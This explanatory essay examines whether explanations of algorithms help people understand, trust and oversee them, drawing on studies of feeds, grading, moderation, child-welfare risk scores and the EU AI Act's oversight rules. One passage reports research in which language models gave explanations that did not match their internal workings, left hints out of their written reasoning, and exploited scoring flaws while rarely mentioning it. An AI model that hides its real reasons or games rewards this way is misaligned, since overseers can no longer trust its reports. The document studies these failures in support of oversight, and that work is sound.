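An obvious way to correct a false theory is to explain how the system works. Some platforms give a reason for each recommendation, the European Union requires companies to disclose how they rank and moderate posts, and anyone can ask a chatbot how it reached its answer. Experiments on such explanations seem to conflict, partly because researchers have measured different outcomes.

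An explanation might give a person a truer theory of the system, help them predict what it will do, make them trust it more, or help them notice its mistakes. Any of these can happen without the others. Someone who learns that a feed ranks posts by predicted reactions has a truer theory, but still can't say which of two posts will come first. The woman in Popowski's experiment who put shorter posts first had a false theory but predicted well. More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. An overseer mainly needs to notice mistakes, but these experiments measured that outcome least often.

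### A mood meter that showed its working

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, asked people to write at least 100 words about an emotional experience while a program called the E-meter rated how positive or negative the text was. The program uses weights for 600 word stems, which the researchers estimated from 6,249 short entries whose writers had also rated their own moods. As someone types, the program adds up the weights of the words it recognizes and moves a gauge that runs from 0 to 100. It ignores context, and its rating differs from the writer's own by about 16 points on average.

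One version showed only the gauge. The other also coloured each recognized word, green for positive and orange or red for negative. Because the program does little more than add up words, the colours revealed almost everything it did, which is rarely possible with a commercial system.

Twelve students tried the E-meter first. Six saw the colours while they wrote, and six saw only the gauge until they had finished. Three of the six who saw only the gauge formed an accurate idea of how it worked. One of the others suspected that it was responding to tone of voice or moving at random. Seeing the colours afterwards cleared up much of this confusion. A student who had called the meter inaccurate and untrustworthy worked out that it rated text word by word, and that it had rated a text about a best friend's arrest too positively because "best friend" sounds positive.

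The colours had the opposite effect on the student whose remark became the paper's title. This student had assumed that the program counted positive and negative words and took their ratio. The theory was close to the truth, but the student began to doubt it after seeing which words the program had picked out.

In the second study, Springer and Whittaker recruited 41 people online, of whom 23 saw only the gauge and 18 also saw the colours. Each person then rated how positive their text was, how positive the meter had scored it, and how accurate the meter was. The gap between the first two ratings measured how far the meter had violated the writer's expectations. Larger gaps were strongly associated with lower accuracy ratings among people who saw only the gauge (r = −0.898, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The association was much weaker among those who also saw the colours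 (r = −0.175).

The regression that Springer and Whittaker fitted to these ratings shows what the colours did at each size of gap.

| Gap between the writer's and the meter's judgement | Predicted accuracy rating, gauge only | Predicted accuracy rating, gauge and colours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 point | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 points | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 points | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Seeing the coloured words made people think less of the meter if it had scored their writing correctly, and more of it if it had scored their writing wrongly. Some in the first group complained that it could not understand context, or that the coloured words did not seem to add up to the score. People in the second group could see that it was at least doing something sensible. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the meter treated "thrilled" as very positive, but still thought it had done a good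 job overall.

Springer and Whittaker explain this by comparing it to conversation. People expect an explanation when something surprises them, and one they didn't need can make them wonder what is wrong.

Whether the colours helped or harmed depends on the outcome. They gave people a clearer theory of the meter but also made them more forgiving of a wrong reading, which is the opposite of what an overseer needs. But the E-meter is mediocre, which nobody can learn from a single reading, and the colours pulled both groups' ratings towards the middle, roughly where they belonged. To test whether people had become better judges of the meter, the researchers would have had to ask them to predict its readings of new texts.

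Only 18 people were in the group that saw the colours, and the 95% confidence interval for their correlation runs from about −0.59 to 0.32, so there may still have been a moderate correlation. The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers could not randomly assign whose text the meter misread, and people who write in ways that confuse it may differ from the rest. The meter also made a moderate number of errors and nothing depended on them, so the result may not hold for a system that is nearly always right or one that makes important decisions.

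### When to explain, and how much

In a companion paper, *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) had 100 people try both versions of the E-meter. Participants expected the version with colours to perform better, but withdrew that judgement after using it. The paper suggests that the colours distracted people and undermined their simple rules of thumb. It proposes disclosing a system's workings in stages, first giving simplified feedback that hides possible errors while people build a working theory, then adding the details later.

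This order may suit an app that someone uses for fun, but it seems wrong for an overseer. A person who forms a theory while the errors are hidden has no reason to look for them, and DeVito's interviews suggest that some people hold firmly to their theories. Springer and Whittaker acknowledge that a system must draw attention to errors when they have serious consequences, and that designers may want a doctor to question a program's advice instead of deferring to it.

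An incident in a university class led to another well-known experiment on how much to explain. Students found that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others, and they were comforted when the instructor promised a statistical correction. They became upset again when the instructor published the original and corrected grades. Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) tested the same sequence on 103 people in an online course where learners graded one another's essays. Each learner had also graded their own essay, so Kizilcec knew who had expected a higher grade than they received.

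Learners received one of three messages at random. The first gave only their grade, and the second added that an algorithm had adjusted it for easy or harsh graders. The third also listed the individual grades from other learners and the adjustments. Kizilcec then measured trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Message | Average trust, grade lower than expected | Average trust, grade about as expected |
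|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed learners, the description of the procedure restored trust, but the extra detail removed it again. Kizilcec concludes that designers should provide neither too little transparency nor too much.

That conclusion treats trust as the goal. The second message told learners that the procedure was fair, and the third gave them the means to check. A learner who saw that the algorithm had lowered a generous set of grades had a specific reason to object, and may have been right to. Kizilcec offers another explanation, that the detail confused people. Those who received the most information did report understanding the system less, but nobody tested their understanding. The self-rating of understanding was one of the four answers that made up the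 trust score, so the experiment could not separate how well people understood the system from how they felt about it. The exact shape of the pattern is also uncertain, because each cell of the table had only about 17 people on average.

Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018), in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, gave people different explanations of Facebook's News Feed and asked about several kinds of judgement separately. Every explanation made people more aware of how the feed works and helped them decide whether it is biased and whether they could control what they see. The explanations helped less with judging whether the feed's output was correct, or whether its behaviour was sensible and consistent.

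A user can learn from a general account of the News Feed that Facebook selects posts by predicted interest. But to judge whether it selected correctly on a particular morning, the user would need to see the posts it left out, as Eslami's participants could with FeedVis.

### Explanations with nothing in them

When an explanation raises trust, its content may not be the cause. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of library users at a photocopier. For a small job, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the researcher said only that they had to make copies, which added no information to the request.

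In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in an app that recommended meals. They asked 30 people to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten received no explanations, and ten received empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten learned that the app would use the mother's age, weight and height to work out figures such as her minimum calorie intake.

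Only two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those with empty explanations and all ten with informative ones. Eight people with empty explanations felt they understood how the app processed the data, slightly more than the six with informative ones. People's feeling that they understand an algorithm is therefore poor evidence that their theory of it is more accurate.

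The explanations may also have affected what people did. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. With ten people per group, a split of four to none would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The supposedly empty explanation of the meals also promised the best result from the recommended dish. Some of those who ordered the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so this promise may have persuaded them more than the mere presence of an explanation did.

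The informative explanations were also untrue, because Eiband and colleagues had built a mock-up that simulated its recommendations and never performed the calorie calculation it described. The study therefore compared vague explanations with detailed ones, and participants had no way to check either.

Empty or false explanations don't always persuade people to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with predictions from an AI. Some people also saw "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. Fewer of these people followed the AI. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, and they may have disagreed with explanations that didn't match their impression of a song, whereas few people have their own view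 of an imaginary woman's calorie needs.

A convincing explanation can do harm when the output is wrong. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and scores from an AI system. The scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also received explanations of the scores. The explanations made little difference when the score was accurate, but when it was too low, the ratings of people who received explanations stayed closer to it than those of people who didn't.

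The explanations seem to have made bad scores more persuasive, although the researchers had expected them to expose the contradiction between a good CV and a bad score. People did move away from inaccurate scores overall, helped by a sense that the scores violated their expectations. They noticed the errors by reading the CV, and the explanation gave them a reason to doubt what they had read.

### Explanations that are false

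A false explanation may leave a person worse off than no explanation, because it gives them a wrong theory from a source that seems reliable. TikTok attaches notes to videos under the heading "Why this video". In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) collected these notes with automated accounts whose activity they controlled, and found them generic and sometimes incompatible with what an account had done. For example, a note must be wrong if it says an account received a video because of its comments when the account has never commented on anything.

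Only someone who keeps a complete record of an account's activity can reliably catch such an error. An ordinary user who reads that they have commented on similar videos will probably assume they did so at some point. The note may also strengthen the common theory that a person's own activity shapes their feed. That theory is broadly true, which makes a false explanation based on it harder to notice.

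The problem is worse with chatbots, because they will fluently explain any answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) compared one such explanation with what happened inside the model. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

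A user who believed that description would have a false theory that nearly always predicts the model's answer correctly, since both methods give 95. The theory would fail only where the two methods give different answers, for instance if the rough estimate went wrong on a longer sum. The model had learned from human text how people explain addition, and had learned separately how to add.

Reasoning models often leave out what influenced their answer, even in the chain of thought they write before answering, which might seem more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning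 acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Even incomplete records can help someone who reads many of them. If a model's records show that it used a hint in a quarter of the cases where it did, and the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of five such records shows this is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. An overseer could therefore find out fairly quickly whether the model ever relies on hints, but not why it gave one particular answer.

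The odds are worse for habits that a model rarely mentions. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned rewards. The models learned to exploit it almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. At 2%, someone reading five records would find a mention of the habit only about 10% of the time.

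Companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages do not describe current ones, but the method can still be used to check an explanation. Researchers change something the explanation ought to mention, then see whether the answer changes and whether the explanation changes too. A user can do a rough version by removing a suggestive remark from a prompt and asking again in a new chat, though one repetition proves little when answers vary by chance.

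### Reasons for moderation decisions

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, examined 32 million posts on Reddit, where volunteer moderators and their software sometimes explain why they removed a post. These explanations often taught people a community's norms, and users who received them had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, so a community could provide them with little work from its moderators.

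Moderators decide whom to give a reason, so this was not an experiment. They may explain more to people who seem willing to learn, and communities that explain their decisions may differ in other ways from those that don't. If the explanations did cause the improvement, they probably helped people predict what moderators would accept. The measure doesn't show whether the removals were right. If a faulty filter removed a user's harmless post and the user then learned to avoid the word that triggered it, that would count as a success.

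Reddit's explanations mostly concern rules, but people punished by software want to know more than that. Kou and Gui (2020), in *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation*, studied a forum for players of the online game League of Legends. The game's moderation algorithms impose penalties ranging from a chat ban to permanent suspension. Players helped one another work out what counts as toxic behaviour, how the system had reached its decision, and what the punished player could do next. Kou and Gui describe this as a way for a community to build knowledge and pass it on. The players' knowledge about behaviour is probably more reliable than their knowledge about the system, because experienced players know the community's norms at first hand but have to guess how the algorithm works.

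The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to answer all three questions, at least in part. When a platform removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because of illegal content or a breach of its rules, it must normally send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must explain the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or rule the platform relied on, whether automation played a part, and how to contest the decision.

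Because the duty covers demotion, a platform generally may not shadowban an EU user for breaking a rule without telling them. It does not have to issue a statement when it shows a post to few people because its models predict few reactions. If platforms complied fully, a creator whose views collapsed without a notice could rule out a penalty, which would improve their theory more than most explanations would.

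Compliance has been uneven. Large platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found a remarkable share of the data inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies in X's data. The platforms also only partly followed the database's structure. The number of records does not show whether each user received a reason they could use, and many of the dancers whom Are surveyed found Instagram's notices too vague to use.

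The act regulates ranking less strictly than moderation. Platforms must disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance and any options for changing them. This disclosure describes the system in general but does not explain why a particular post appeared. A long list of criteria can comply with the act without helping users predict the ranking, since Popowski's participants predicted well only when an available, compact and aligned idea captured it. The duty to offer a version without profiling may improve users' theories more, because anyone can compare the two feeds and see what profiling changes.

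### Controls that do nothing, and controls that work

People also learn about a system by adjusting it, if the adjustment has an effect. *The illusion of control* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2018) tested feed settings whose effects were hard for users to check. Some settings worked and others changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a setting, whether or not it worked. When the results surprised them, they often blamed themselves, even if the setting was random.

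Someone who moves a slider marked "popularity" and gets a random set of posts can usually find a few that fit, so they can easily come to believe that the slider works. If they find none and conclude that they used the slider badly, they have no reason to report a fault.

A much larger experiment found that the effect on satisfaction is small. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had no setting, some had a slider that selected threads by their number of likes, some had an identical slider that only shuffled the threads, and some had a button that swapped the first two. The 2018 study had found that a sham slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, but here the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

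Hsu and colleagues suspected that they had found less than the original study because few of their participants were regular Twitter users with their own feeds. They repeated the test with Twitter users and again found little. A more likely explanation is that the original study displayed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider, even a random one, had the real benefit of giving people more posts to read. In the new experiment, people could scroll to see more.

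The researchers also tested why a sham setting might please people. Only people who used a slider were slightly more satisfied, apparently because they felt more in control. The researchers estimated that using the sham slider raised the probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Satisfaction did not rise among people who clicked the swap button, saw a shuffled feed without a setting, or had a slider but didn't use it. About 70% of the participants who had a slider never touched it. These results fit the theory that people expected the setting to improve the feed and then saw an improvement, though the researchers did not ask about expectations, because asking can change them.

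Sham settings therefore seem less effective at soothing users than the first study suggested. They could still distort users' theories, though neither study tested this directly. Someone who wrongly believes they have filtered a feed by popularity could read the news in it differently, even if the setting makes them no happier.

People may also not realize when a control does work. The "Not interested" buttons on YouTube and TikTok reduce unwanted videos under some conditions, but their effect is gradual and hard to see. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, August 2026) describes a browser extension of the same name, meant to overcome this problem on YouTube Shorts, the site's feed of short videos. Users state in plain language what they want to see more of or avoid, such as "New York Restaurants". A language model turns the phrase into a list of matching topics, which the user can inspect and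 correct.

Compass then searches for matching videos and watches and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more like them. This automates a workaround many users already use, on the theory that their activity shapes the feed. Because YouTube may respond slowly or not at all, Compass also inserts wanted videos and removes unwanted ones itself. It briefly notifies users of what it has done and sometimes asks, as they scroll, whether a video fits one of their requests.

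Fifteen people tried the idea over ten days, eight with Compass and seven with a reduced version in which they had to open a separate page to change their requests or steer the feed again. Videos of the kind people had asked for made up 49.3% of the feed with Compass and 20.3% with the reduced version. The two versions did not differ significantly in how well they kept out unwanted videos. Compass users corrected or refined their requests 11.5 times each on average, while the other group made one refinement in total. One person in that group forgot the system existed. Another could not tell whether their requests were too vague, so did not know how to improve them.

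Compass users also felt more in control, rating their control at 5.28 on average against 4.19. Given the experiments with sham sliders, that feeling alone is weak evidence that the control worked, and the frequent notifications may have contributed to it. The change in the feed is better evidence. To separate the effect of the notifications from that of the changed feed, Barua and colleagues would need a third group that received the notifications while its feed stayed the same. They recruited participants through personal connections, alternated them between the two versions, and call their results suggestive.

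The researchers did not ask whether people understood YouTube's algorithm any better. Compass users may have learned only how Compass behaves, which was enough to get more of what they wanted. They also pressed YouTube's like and dislike buttons significantly more often than the other group. The researchers think this is because a click could prompt Compass to suggest a new request immediately, whereas the same click on YouTube alone has no visible result.

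## Field studies of people whose job is to oversee an algorithm

Misunderstanding a video feed mostly harms the person using it, but an assigned overseer who misunderstands a system may harm other people, such as a family that a welfare agency investigates without good reason. European law therefore lists what an overseer should be able to do.

### What the law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a public benefit. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable an overseer to:

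- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

The article requires a provider to make this understanding possible, but does not require anyone to check that an overseer has it. The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires organizations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of overreliance. For example, a provider can warn about automation bias in a manual but cannot control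 how many cases an agency gives each worker.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The regulation also softened a general duty to educate staff. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to support that knowledge.

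### Learning a risk score by guesswork

Researchers have studied the overseers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, especially closely. Call screeners take reports of possible abuse or neglect from teachers, relatives and others. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on hundreds of items in public records to predict mainly whether the authorities will later remove a child from home. It gives each case a score from 1 to 20. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. A removal score of 18 or more makes an investigation "mandatory", but a supervisor can override this.

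For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors over two visits. Most of these workers knew very little about how the tool worked or what data it used, even after years with it. One asked the interviewer to explain it. Workers remembered training on how to run the tool, but few recalled anyone telling them which factors it considered or how much each counted. The screen shows only a number or a message that a decision is mandatory.

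The county publishes documentation about the tool online but deliberately told its own workers little about it. The tool's designers and administrators feared that workers who understood it would alter the inputs to get the score they wanted. A member of the public who read the documentation could therefore know more about the tool than the workers overseeing it.

The workers developed folk theories. Screeners researched a family's history and then bet informally on the score. They discussed surprising scores with colleagues in their open office, and some computed scores to learn how much particular factors mattered.

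The betting game gives quick, clear feedback, so screeners may well become good at predicting the score. But they learn what score the tool will produce, not whether that score is right. A screener who has learned that families with long histories get high scores will expect a 19 for such a family, and will have no reason to be surprised by it when it is wrong.

One of the workers' theories was that the tool gives high scores to families with many reports against them. This is correct, since repeated reports can raise the score. Workers combined the theory with what they knew of the case. For instance, if separated parents kept reporting each other during a dispute, a screener might conclude that the reports had raised the score even though the child was in no danger.

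Workers also corrected for facts the tool did not have. In one case the score seemed high mainly because the inputs included a child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The workers found no other sign of immediate danger and overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no record of the visit, and the workers sent the case for investigation.

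Other theories could mislead workers. One supervisor described colleagues puzzling over a score of 19 when nothing in the allegations seemed to justify it. They evidently expected the score to match the seriousness of the call. The tool takes in the current allegation only as a broad category, such as "neglect", and predicts what will happen to the child later. Someone who judges the score by the call alone might dismiss a 19 that reflects a real warning in the family's records. But workers have good reason to care about the allegation, because they are deciding whether the call justifies an investigation. Kawakami and colleagues found that workers knew the tool was predicting something different from what they had to decide, and adjusted their use of it accordingly.

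The interviews recorded what workers believed had caused a particular score, and those beliefs may be wrong. If a screener attributes a high score to feuding parents when it comes from something more serious, the screener will dismiss a warning for a bad reason. The interviews make such mistakes plausible but don't show how common they are.

### How workers handled wrong scores

A technical fault let researchers see what workers do when the score is wrong. After the tool's launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool treated parts of a family's history as if they had never happened. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 referrals, from before and after the launch, in which workers had a real choice.

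Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Where they were wrong, workers' decisions matched the recalculated score better than the displayed one.

| What the worker saw | Recalculated result | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 | Higher than displayed | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" investigation | All cases with this label | 66% |
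| "Mandatory" investigation | Not mandatory | 57% |

The investigations mostly supported the workers' judgement. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, the agency later provided services to more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, but to only 15% of the others.

The workers did pay attention to the tool, although ignoring it would have produced much the same pattern, because families whose scores were too low had more troubling records. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the cases for which the recalculated scores made investigation mandatory, up from 58% of comparable cases before it, while the overall share of cases they investigated stayed at around 45%.

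They were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, an inflated score made little visible difference to how often they investigated. A study of sentencing in Maryland, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, found the opposite imbalance. When a clerical error made a recommended sentence too long, judges tended to discount it, but they were more likely to go along with recommendations that were too short for violent offences. Overseers may therefore be more likely to catch the mistakes they most fear making than other mistakes.

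De-Arteaga and colleagues think the call screeners did well partly because they could still look up the records themselves and had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. If so, the screeners corrected the scores using what they knew about each case and needed no theory of the tool. That knowledge let them avoid mistakes in individual cases, but it did not reveal the fault. A better theory of the tool might have revealed it, because a screener who knew that past reports should raise the score, and who kept seeing low scores for families with many reports, would have had a reason to call the developers.

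De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have found the fault if the tool had shown the values it was using. They add that workers might also have trusted those values and stopped checking the original records, which would have made them miss more dangerous cases.

Workers who have never screened calls without the tool may be less able to correct it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners in Allegheny followed the score more closely than senior ones who had worked without it. Senior screeners also sent more cases for investigation when the score and other characteristics were the same. These differences don't necessarily mean that senior screeners made better decisions. But if the ability to spot a bad score comes from years of working without scores, an agency with high staff turnover will gradually lose that ability.

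### Racial gaps in who gets investigated

Workers' discretion can also bring in their own biases. But *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reported that workers' discretion in Allegheny had made racial disparities in decisions smaller than they would have been with the tool alone. Shortly afterwards, the county told the researchers that its own analysis used different data and exclusion rules, and gave them a corrected dataset. They repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

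| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating every high score | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only "mandatory" scores | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Stapleton and colleagues compare the second and third rows. That comparison could mislead, because investigating every high score would also mean investigating many more children than the workers did. The last row, derived from their counts, avoids this problem. Investigating only the "mandatory" cases would produce a larger gap than the workers did, while covering far fewer children.

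The first two rows show that the gap was almost as wide before the tool arrived, so workers mainly prevented the tool from widening it. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that decisions were better, because that depends on how much danger each child was in. The original analysis found the tool alone more accurate than workers using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. In the corrected data the workers were ahead, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also point out that this measure counts a decision as right if it agrees with the outcome the tool was built to predict, which workers were not trying to predict.

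Workers may have narrowed the gap partly by giving less weight to old criminal records. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that one worker saw no connection between a prison term ten years ago and a child's present situation. If police and courts have treated Black parents more harshly, discounting old convictions would have this effect even if the worker never thought about race.

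*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment elsewhere, suggests that a score can also help workers reduce a gap. In the experiment, access to a similar tool reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. Teams heard the full account of the call before anyone looked at the score, then discussed the case until they agreed unanimously. This order may matter because people who hear the facts first have something to compare the score with. They need that comparison because these tools make many mistakes. In Allegheny, if one child was later removed from home and another was not, the tool ranked the first as riskier only about 72% of the time.

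### Overseers who know no more than the algorithm

Human judgement looked much worse in experiments on pretrial decisions. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. Some participants also saw an algorithm's prediction. These participants still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. The algorithm's predictions also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), by the same pair, also tested loan decisions and found that people did not rely on an algorithm more when it performed better.

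These participants were not judges, and nobody's freedom depended on their answers. More importantly, they read only short profiles and had no other information they could use to correct the algorithm. Kawakami and colleagues observe that this is true of much research on AI-assisted decisions, whereas hotline workers can talk to the caller. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. People seem poor at improving on an algorithm by thinking harder about the same data, but do better when they know something the algorithm does not.

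Professional judges deciding real cases do not always do better, though. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after courts introduced a risk score. Judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black, and judges in counties with a higher share of white residents followed the score more. Overrides therefore widened the gap in Kentucky, although they narrowed a gap in another setting.

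Hospital doctors also have to decide what to do with unexplained results. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital as they used AI tools to look for breast cancer or lung cancer, or to estimate the age of a child's bones. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department consistently used the tool's results in their final decisions. They took the time to question each result and relate it to what they could see themselves. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and they made their final decisions without using the tools' results.

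Doctors at a hospital in that position officially oversee an AI system, but the arrangement has little effect. A warning about automation bias would not help them, because they are not relying on the tool too much.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

Explaining an AI's results may not fix the trouble that unexplained results cause. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI assistant about as accurate as they were, and asked them to judge whether reviews were positive or to answer questions from a law school admission test. People with the assistant did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, much as explanations made low scores for job applicants more persuasive in the experiment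 by Hunsicker's team.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) report five studies in which 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit. An explanation saves little effort in an easy maze, because people can solve it themselves. A hard maze takes a long time to solve, but people can quickly follow a marked route to see whether it hits a wall. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking easier. The amount of money at stake also affected how much people relied on the AI.

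A maze suits this theory because a wrong route visibly runs into a wall. Errors in predictions about people's lives are rarely so easy to see. If a screener were told that a family's score was high because of five earlier reports, they could read those reports and see whether they were serious, but not whether the child would be safe next year. A list of statistical weights would give the screener nothing to check.

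People who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, have more to check. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used agents based on language models for simulated everyday jobs such as booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out, and people could be involved at either stage. This worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary. But people readily trusted plans that merely looked plausible. They seem to have assumed that a plausible plan was correct, which is the same mistake as taking a fluent explanation for a true one.

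These were ordinary users in a short simulation, and a professional who supervises agents all day might learn to be warier. The professional's job would also be harder than a call screener's in one respect, because the screeners in Allegheny could compare the score with records and callers that did not depend on the tool, whereas an agent's supervisor may have little except the agent's own account of its work. Gaube and colleagues point out that dependencies between agents in a multi-agent system create further ways to fail.

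### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Green draws a severe conclusion from evidence of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviews 41 such policies. The argument runs as follows:

1. Governments rely on human oversight to protect people from faulty algorithms.
2. Oversight can protect people only if overseers can recognize bad outputs and correct them.
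3. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. Oversight policies therefore fail to give the protection they promise.
5. The promise nevertheless makes faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm they cause.

Green concludes that such policies create a false sense of security and proposes relying on institutions instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

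The argument depends mostly on its third step, which has some support from broader evidence. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. That is a demanding standard, because an overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent a few disastrous errors. The Allegheny workers show that people can sometimes do the job, since they caught many scores that were dangerously low, but they were unreliable and also missed many inflated ones.

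Defenders of oversight reply that good design, training and working conditions can supply the missing abilities. Gaube and colleagues call for trained staff, suitable displays, enough time and clear responsibilities. They also divide oversight among several people. A radiologist might correct single reports, while a developer watches for trends across thousands of cases and a compliance officer enforces the rules. Such a division could have helped with the Allegheny fault, because someone looking at aggregate data could have noticed all the zeros that no screener did.

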